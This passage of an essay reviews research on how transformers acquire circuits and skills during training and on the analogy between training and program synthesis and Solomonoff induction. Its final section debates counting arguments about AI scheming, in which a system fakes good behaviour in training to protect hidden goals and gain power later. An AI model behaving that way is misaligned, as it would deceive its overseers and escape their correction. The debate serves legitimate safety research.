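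Later work confirmed that trained models use these heads, though some models rely on them more than others. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test of pattern matching, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing that head clearly damaged copying in three models but had a weak or uncertain effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the other main component of the same layer, which doesn't move information between tokens, did at least comparable damage.

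### Looking for the part that comes first

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how the parts of the circuit affect one another's learning. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters, followed by one of the two again without its label. The network had to give the missing label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. For a while the network guessed between the two labels it had just seen. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy jumped from 50 to 99.99 per cent.

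The researchers then repeated the training while overwriting the activity of chosen parts so that they worked perfectly from the first step, a method they call clamping. Supplying only the previous-token head's attention pattern made little difference to the shape of the loss curve. When they supplied everything the first layer does, the jump took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation and left only the copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau.

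They concluded that three parts have to come together: the first layer's record of previous tokens, the matching in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. They did not find one that has to form first. A simplified version of their mathematical model explains the plateau. Let three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the strengths of the three parts, and let the circuit work when their product is 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

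$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. Each part learns slowly because the others are still weak, much like the relevant weights in sparse parity.

Singh and colleagues presume that neither head in the induction circuit lowers the loss by itself. If that is right, the circuit is a poor example of incremental construction, at least on this task, because no early part would be useful before the rest exists. The parts do strengthen one another as they grow.

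The experiment also gives a reason to distrust removal tests, which can understate how much a network uses a part. The strongest induction head could reach 98 per cent accuracy with all the other second-layer heads switched off, but removing it from the full network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker heads compensated.

### Strategies that share parts

A second study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the network could now either read the label from the sequence or remember it. There were 12,800 kinds of character, and every sequence included an example of the kind the network had to label.

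The network first learned to read labels from the sequence. It later lost this ability and ended up using a hybrid strategy, in which it has memorized the label for each character but outputs that label only if it appears in the sequence. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

Both strategies use the same second layer. The first-layer heads change from recording the previous token to recording the current one. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, provided their own second layer had already formed.

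The shared layer helps the reading strategy to form. On data that only reading could solve, new networks stalled for a long time, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. Second layers from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier ones had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, reading no longer emerged, even on data that allowed it.

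This is good evidence of dependence, but training did more than add parts to a program. It kept one part and reused it in a different program, while it overwrote the other part and the skill disappeared. But the reading strategy persisted when the example in the sequence was exactly the same image as the one to label, including in a larger network with 12 layers.

### Stages in training on text

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also divided training into stages, both for a language model and for a transformer trained on a regression task. They tracked the learning coefficient around the current weights, the same measure of a region's size that Hennick and De Baerdemacker used. The coefficient changed in distinct periods, which coincided with changes in each network's internal structure and behaviour. This doesn't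 show that one stage makes the next possible.

Language models learn simple patterns in text first. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared models' predictions with word frequencies, the statistics of sequences of up to five words, and similarity of meaning. Models passed through the same phases whatever their size or training data, learning short sequences before longer ones. This held for three architectures, though for two of them only in versions with fewer than 170 million weights.

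In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, at 32 of the 154 published checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activity in one layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. All checkpoints share the dictionary, but a feature's strength can differ between them, so researchers can track each feature through training.

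Until about step 1,000, the models learned little beyond the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Most features then began to form. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

That order differs from what we would expect if the two parts were useful only together. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that information about the previous token, which the first part provides, has other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word that the model reads as several tokens. The first part could therefore lower the error before any induction head exists, as incremental construction requires.

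They also found signs of selection. They took a partly trained model with a working previous-token head and fed the output of that head's layer into the same model at its random starting weights. The best pattern-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that improved were among the strongest matchers in the final model. The starting weights therefore seem to make certain heads more likely to become induction heads, though 0.122 is far below the score of a working one.

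More complex features tend to peak later in training, but the correlation is modest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each feature peaked, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually.

The researchers also tested which features the smaller model uses to choose the verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. But the most important feature changed several times. Training seems to have both added to this circuit and repeatedly revised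 it.

The evidence on whether early features survive is similarly mixed. Ge and colleagues found that most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens and found that detectors for particular tokens faded as detectors for grammatical categories grew stronger. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether the token detectors were parts of the grammatical ones or were replaced by them.

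### Do composite skills follow their components?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the order in which language models learn skills. The researchers tested models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines adding "-ing" with writing in capitals.

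The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Copying came first, and arithmetic with several steps came late. The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80 per cent, then calculated a rank correlation for each of 45 pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Two 7-billion-weight models trained on very different data, one mostly on code, still had a correlation of 0.87.

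The result depends on the threshold. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They argue that a weak model can reach half its own best score without being able to do the task. This is a fair objection, but it means the stable order concerns when models become competent, not when they start to learn.

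In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its components. They learned it before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random, the composite would come first in a third of cases, or about 25, so the pattern is clearly not due to chance.

The order in which skills appear is still weak evidence that models build composite skills out of simpler ones. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time has passed the threshold on both, but if it chains them and the errors are independent, it gets the composite right only 72 per cent of the time. The composite can therefore pass the threshold later even if the model has nothing left to build. A model that learned the composite by a separate route might also learn it late, because text rarely contains such combinations. The experiments with parent and child parities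 showed that changing how often tasks appear can be enough to change the order in which models learn them.

Liu and colleagues found further evidence that a composite task's components do not fully explain how a model learns it. They used tasks that the model represents similarly to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.11 when they used all the other tasks and 0.24 when they used only the simple ones. Composite tasks evidently have something in common that their components lack, perhaps the need to chain steps.

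### Blocking a part during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words. During normal training, some of its attention heads suddenly begin to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues blocked this attention pattern to see whether the later skill would still appear.

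The researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded this syntactic attention. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps. Lower loss is better, and guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
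| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Blocking syntactic attention removed the sudden improvement in grammar and lowered the final grammar score. Rewarding it raised the loss even more than blocking it did, so interfering with attention is damaging in itself. But the reward left the grammar score unchanged, which suggests that the lower score came from the missing syntactic attention and not just from the interference. The blocked models still kept 17 of the 24 percentage points by which ordinary models beat guessing, so they must have handled much of the grammar in other ways.

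Briefly blocking syntactic attention at the start of training slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think early syntactic attention crowds out another useful strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 when syntactic attention is blocked. When they kept up the penalty well beyond that point, syntactic attention never made its usual jump. Among ordinary runs with different random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at language. This could happen if a model needs only a certain minimum of it, but it doesn't fit a simple account in which grammatical ability depends on this structure alone.

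Şahin and colleagues ran the corresponding test for induction heads in a model with 1 billion weights. During training, they ignored the model's errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text, since an induction head could have predicted it. These made up 31.7 per cent of the tokens. They also trained a comparison model, ignoring its errors on the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued random repeated sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, the comparison model 93.5 per cent, and the model trained without errors on repeated pairs 13.3 per cent.

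By the end of training, the ordinary model had developed 12 strong induction heads and the blocked model only one. The blocked model still did almost as well on 34 tasks in which a model sees five examples and must do more than copy to produce an answer, such as naming a country's capital. It averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model, a much smaller gap than would be expected if in-context learning in general depended on induction heads. When none of the five examples contained the right answer, the blocked model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1, and it acquired the skill at about the same time as the ordinary model.

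This is the clearest case in which an early circuit turned out not to be a prerequisite for a skill that seemed to depend on it. Some copying survived, so a weak induction circuit might still have helped, and accuracy was low in both models. But a model with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results. The finding should lower our confidence in claims that one skill depends on another because it appears later in training, since induction heads had looked like a convincing example.

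Researchers can also control whether and when induction heads form by changing the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet gave repeated patterns more or less weight when training a 3-million-parameter model. Increasing the weight made induction heads form earlier, and reducing it enough prevented them from forming. The experiment doesn't show whether later skills depend on induction heads.

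The studies therefore reach different levels of evidence:

| Study | Networks | Strongest evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | Two transformers | Order | Geometry, structure and behaviour change in the same periods |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 13 billion weights | Order | Composite tasks usually follow their components |
| Ge and colleagues | 160 million and 6.9 billion weights | Order; use in the smaller model | A few dozen features support each tested skill |
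| Singh and colleagues, 2024 | Two layers | Dependence, by supplying parts | Parts speed one another up, with no fixed order |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Two layers | Dependence, by supplying parts | A shared layer helps a strategy that later vanishes |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Dependence, by blocking | Grammar gets worse but doesn't disappear |
| Şahin and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Dependence, by blocking | The later skill arrives on time |

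### Smooth curves and missing parts

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly during training, but a smooth curve can be made up of many small, abrupt steps. If 10,000 steps at different times each lowered the loss by 0.0001, the loss would fall by 1 in total with no visible drop.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for learning steps that ordinary loss curves hide. They tracked the loss on each example and divided every change in it among directions in weight space. They then grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions, while grouping by direction also picked out the examples that require carrying.

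This is better evidence than a jump in a curve alone, because carrying is a real category that the method was not given. It shows that training has more separate events than are visible in the total loss, but not that carrying reused what the model had learned about single digits. It also doesn't show that all smooth learning consists of hidden jumps, since Ge and colleagues saw individual features grow gradually.

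A more basic objection is that many networks may not have clearly separate parts, and without them we can't ask which part was learned first. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the network memorized labels for 12,800 kinds of character using only eight heads in its second layer. No head had an obvious share of the work, and the researchers suspect that the associations overlap across all eight. The networks that learned the 16-bit parity also had dense connections with no visible structure.

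One reply is that researchers have been looking at the wrong level. A part may be a pattern spread over many heads or units, or a direction in weight space, and would then look disordered to anyone inspecting one unit at a time. The carrying example supports this reply, and so does modular addition, where researchers could explain activity spread over many units by describing it in terms of frequencies.

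But the reply can also make the claim unfalsifiable, because one can always propose another level. The tools make this easy. A crosscoder describes any activity as a sum of features, and Ge and colleagues found many features already present in the random starting weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites evidence that dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. So a feature in a dictionary is not necessarily part of the model's program.

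A fair test would fix the level in advance. Researchers would identify features in one training run and predict which later skills depend on them. They would then suppress those features in a new run, with unrelated features as a control. Ge and colleagues removed features only from saved checkpoints.

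## What the answer changes about calling training program synthesis

The case for describing deep learning as program synthesis is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trained networks contain programs made of reusable parts.
2. Solomonoff induction, which weights every program by its length, is the ideal way to learn programs from data.
3. Deep learning therefore succeeds because it is a tractable version of Solomonoff induction.

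The claim that networks contain programs has good support in some cases, such as modular addition, and little in others, such as the densely connected networks that learned a 16-bit parity. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A method that uses little compute can find some of the same programs as an ideal method without having the property that makes the ideal method good. For Solomonoff induction, that property is a guarantee about prediction.

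### Solomonoff's guarantee

Suppose a predictor gives a probability for each bit of a sequence before seeing it. If it gave probability $p$ to the bit that comes, its loss on that bit is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a coin-flip guess has a loss of one bit. The total loss on a sequence $x$ is $\log_2(1/P(x))$, where $P(x)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

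Solomonoff's method combines all computable predictors, giving predictor $i$ a weight $w_i$. The combined probability of $x$ is a sum over all of them, so it is at least as large as any single term, $w_iP_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$L_{\text{mix}}(x)\le L_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

If a predictor that takes $\ell$ bits to write down has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the combined predictor's penalty against it is at most $\ell$ bits. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, describes this penalty as no more than the rival predictor's complexity. Against a 100-bit rival, the combined predictor loses at most 100 extra bits in total, an average of 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced the data.

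The proof needs only that every rival has a positive weight. Other positive weights would also give a constant penalty, though a different one for each rival. Sterkenburg (2026) therefore doubts in *Solomonoff Induction* that the preference for short programs explains why the method works.

No learner that runs on a computer can have this guarantee against all computable rivals. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so a rival that runs the predictor and applies the same rule loses nothing.

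A further problem is that gradient descent keeps only one setting of the network's weights, not a weighted collection of all programs. If training can't reach a program, that program in effect has weight zero, and the penalty $\log_2(1/w)$ has no limit. For example, in a sparse parity with ten relevant bits out of 1,000, specifying which ten takes about 78 bits. Solomonoff's method would therefore lose only about 78 bits, plus a fixed amount for the instruction to multiply the ten, before it predicted the labels as well as someone who knew the rule. A network that is still guessing after a million examples has lost a million bits, one per example.

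### Short programs and reachable programs

The experiment with 30 input bits shows that a shorter program can be harder to learn. Specifying the ten-bit product takes about 25 bits, enough to pick out ten of the 30 positions. Specifying the staircase that leads up to the same product also requires the order of those positions, for a total of about 47 bits, and its program must also add up the terms. By length alone, the product should be far more likely than the staircase, but the network learned only the staircase.

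Training can also find solutions that have no short program. When Mingard and colleagues randomized a fifth of the labels on 10,000 images, their networks still fitted every label. For nearly all random choices of labels, a program needs several thousand bits to record which ones are wrong. Gradient descent found a solution that long, even though it missed a 25-bit one in another task.

One reply is that, on natural data, the programs that training can reach may also tend to be short. The program for column addition is short because it uses the same piece for every column, and a network could learn it in stages because each correct digit lowers the error. If most natural tasks are like this, a learner that finds reachable programs will usually find short ones too. A few network designs work on many tasks, which gives this reply some support.

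Even everyday data contains exceptions, such as encrypted files. A 256-bit key and a standard decryption program turn an encrypted file into readable text, but nobody expects a network to discover the key from the encrypted files alone. A defender of the comparison to Solomonoff induction could answer that people don't ask networks to do this. But then deep learning succeeds partly because of which tasks people choose and what partial answers the data provides, which is a different explanation from a resemblance to Solomonoff induction.

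Sterkenburg objects more generally to calling any practical method an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and for any finite limit on time and program length, one can design a universal computer on which the method in question is the only program that runs within that limit. By this standard, every computable predictor is an approximation, including very bad ones. The choice of computer also affects the comparison above, because a built-in staircase instruction could make the staircase the shorter program. Reachability doesn't depend on this choice, and researchers can measure it for a given network and training procedure by running the training.

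Sterkenburg applies this objection to Mingard and colleagues' finding that random networks favour functions that a standard compression method can shorten. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to treat that compression method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but ordinary compression software can't shorten them. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data suit the network's particular bias.

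### What synthesis methods do

Even if training doesn't approximate Solomonoff induction in any useful sense, it could still be program synthesis, because researchers use the term for methods that differ greatly in how much each step builds on earlier ones.

Bottom-up enumeration does build programs step by step, because it reuses small programs in larger ones. From $x$ and 1 it can make $x+1$, and from two copies of that it can make $(x+1)(x+1)$. It keeps $x+1$ because no program already in the pool gives the same outputs on the example inputs, whether or not $x+1$ is close to the right answer. So it can keep a part that doesn't lower the error, which incremental construction can't do.

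Other methods reason backwards from the specification. As Chaudhuri explains, top-down search can use automatic deduction to split a task into subgoals. Suppose a program should turn "Jane Morris Goodall" into "J. M. Goodall". If its last operation joins two strings and the first is "J. ", the rest of the program has the smaller task of producing "M. Goodall". Deduction can also rule out whole families of programs. The output contains full stops and the input has none, so no program that only copies pieces of the input can work.

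Some systems store sets of programs instead of single candidates. If a program has ten slots and four pieces fit each slot, 40 stored pieces represent about a million complete programs. Constraint solvers, which did well in the TerpreT comparison, keep the rules they derive from contradictions.

Library learning combines enumeration and building in one system. In *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, Ellis, Morales and colleagues describe an algorithm called EC2 that repeats three steps on a set of related tasks. It first enumerates programs from the most probable to the least and keeps those that solve a task. It then looks for fragments that the solutions share and adds them to its library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need.

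In one experiment, EC2 had 236 tasks on lists of numbers, half for training and half for testing. It started with 21 basic operations and added 38 functions. One of these finds the largest number in a list, which takes nine symbols in the original operations. Calling it from the library takes two, its name and the list. Shorter programs can make the search much smaller, even with a larger library. Ignoring grammar and variables, there are about 38 billion ways to choose eight operations in a row from 21, but only about 205,000 ways to choose three from the enlarged library of 59.

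EC2's functions also build on one another. When it searched for formulas to fit curves, it first made a function that adds a constant to $x$, then used it to make a straight line, then a quadratic, and so on up to a fourth-degree polynomial. This resembles a staircase, except that the steps came from solving separate tasks rather than from partial success on one. Ellis and colleagues chose plain enumeration partly to show that a good library can make even a simple search practical. They used gradient descent to find the numerical constants in a formula, which enumeration handles badly.

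HOUDINI, which Chaudhuri also describes, combines the methods differently. It searches through possible arrangements of neural modules, trains each complete arrangement by gradient descent, and saves the modules from the solution for later tasks.

The methods differ in what they keep from earlier work, and why:

| Method | What it keeps | Why it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal enumeration | Nothing | – |
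| Bottom-up enumeration | Small programs | Their outputs differ from those of programs already kept |
| Deduction | Smaller subgoals | They follow from the specification |
| Constraint solving | Rules that exclude candidates | Each follows from a contradiction |
| Library learning | Program fragments | They occur in solutions to several tasks |
| Incremental construction | Parts of a program | They already lower the error |

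Program synthesis therefore includes both methods that build programs and methods that enumerate them, so training can count as program synthesis either way. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, used the term even more broadly in an online note, *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (dmurfet, 2018), applying it to ways of assembling programs that range from writing code by hand to training a network.

### What a precise claim would need

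To claim that training constructs programs, and not just that it ends with them, researchers would need to define what counts as a program in weight space. The definition would have to use more than the network's outputs to specify when two settings of the weights run the same program and what parts a program has.

They would also need to explain how training moves a network from one program to another. Given a network that can already add two digits, the theory should predict whether training can extend it to four, roughly how long this takes, and which parts survive. It would then be possible to test the conjecture that programs with shared structure lie close together, where "close" currently has no agreed meaning.

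The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought no such notion of distance was possible. In an essay that dmurfet quotes, he argued that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic effects. This is true of ordinary code, where changing a plus sign to a minus sign can turn an adder into a subtractor, with no program halfway between.

Neural networks avoid the problem because their weights vary continuously, but it is then unclear where one program ends and another begins. Murfet knew of two cases in which a "space of programs" was more than another name for a set of programs: neural networks and a smoothed version of Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that theorists use to define computation. In both cases, one can differentiate the program itself to find how a small change in it affects the loss.

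### What singular learning theory offers

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. In a simpler model, the loss rises in every direction from the best setting. In a neural network, the loss stays flat in some directions, and the best settings can form valleys with crossings or sharp points, which are called singularities.

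The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which, as in the work on SGD as a fluid in porous rock, is lower for larger regions. With $n$ examples, the Bayesian posterior gives a region with average loss $L$ a share roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

Suppose two programs fit the data equally well, one with $\lambda=3$ and the other with $\lambda=5$. With 1,000 examples, the region around the first gets about $1000^{2}$ (a million) times as much posterior probability as the region around the second, ignoring smaller terms.

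A slightly wrong program can also have more posterior weight than the correct one until there is enough data. Suppose its average loss is 0.01 higher, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 2. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives it about 45 times the weight of the correct program. With 2,000 examples, the correct program has about 120 times the weight of the wrong one. This change comes from adding data, not from taking more training steps, though it looks like learning in stages. The posterior can also move between regions that no downhill path connects.

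*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) connects this theory to explicit programs. Each rule of a Turing machine specifies a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move. The paper replaces each of these entries with a set of probabilities, and the machine draws a value at random whenever it reads the entry. Ordinary programs are the points where every probability is 0 or 1, and the space between them is smooth, so the loss has a gradient everywhere. The programs that solve a task are singularities of the loss.

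Clift and colleagues tested this on two small problems, one of which was to detect whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They looked for solutions with a random walk that samples from the posterior. They could have used gradient descent in principle, but they cited the TerpreT results to note that it struggles in practice to find solutions in spaces like this. The space also contains blends of programs that fit the data perfectly without being any single program, which also makes it harder to say which program a point represents.

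In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) asked what the shape of the loss around a program shows about how the program works. They introduced small errors into the machine's reading of its rules and worked out which errors changed its answers. For the machine that detects an A, there are 30 kinds of single error. When the machine ran for two steps on six short strings, 24 of these errors never changed the answer by themselves. The effects of the other six overlapped, so the loss curved upwards in only four independent directions. One of the four corresponds to an error that makes the machine reject a string after correctly accepting it.

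Such errors can affect two programs differently even when both compute the same function, so the programs can have different learning coefficients. The posterior can then give more weight to one than the other. A learner might therefore favour column addition over a table of sums if the column program can be changed in more ways without harm. Murfet and Troiani showed that built-in error correction lowers the upper bound on a program's learning coefficient.

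They acknowledge that the geometry depends on how the program is encoded and on the universal machine that runs it. If that machine contains a lookup table that skips part of the calculation, the geometry no longer reflects the skipped part. Their analysis also fixes the number of steps in advance, and they have no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with. They expect that most other ways of smoothing programs would show no deep connection between geometry and structure. The claim that neural networks have such a connection is therefore a hypothesis, though the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in transformers are consistent with it.

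So far, the theory describes programs as points more fully than it describes the paths between them. It explains why a Bayesian learner might prefer one of two programs that give the same outputs, but it doesn't yet list the programs in a realistic network or predict how long gradient descent takes to get from one to the next.

### Counting arguments about AI goals

The difference between a random draw and a path also affects an argument in AI safety. Some researchers worry that an AI system could behave well in training only because it wants to gain power later, which they call scheming or deceptive alignment. A counting argument for this worry starts from the claim that many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for the intended reasons. If training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit its data, it will probably pick one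 that leads to scheming.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* separates a strict version of this argument from a looser one that he finds more persuasive. In the looser version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems trained with standard methods.

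Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set do no better than chance on new inputs, yet real networks often do much better, so we can't assume that every possibility is equally likely.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, answered that the comparison with generalization counted the wrong things. A careful argument counts weight settings or programs, which counts simple functions more heavily, and that count does predict generalization. This is a good answer, and the experiments with random networks support it. But it makes the original argument harder to complete, because someone would have to show that schemers take up more of the weight space than systems with the intended goals, and that training ends in different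 regions roughly in proportion to their size. Nobody has measured either for the goals of a large AI system. Small trained networks closely match random draws on some tasks but fail to on others, such as sparse parity.

If the result of training depends on the path, counting the goals that fit the data is weaker evidence for scheming, because training may never come near most of those goals. But path dependence doesn't make scheming unlikely. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considered both path-dependent and path-independent training and thought the danger was serious in both. In the path-dependent case, a system might first pick up goals that only roughly match the intended ones, then learn enough about its training to protect those goals by performing well. Training would then do little to correct them.

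That story depends on the order of events. A system that acquired the intended goals before it understood its training would have nothing to hide. In the small parity experiments, changing how often each task appeared reversed the order in which a network learned them, so developers may have some control over the order. But parity tasks are very different from goals, so this result may not carry over, and training could also produce the wrong order.
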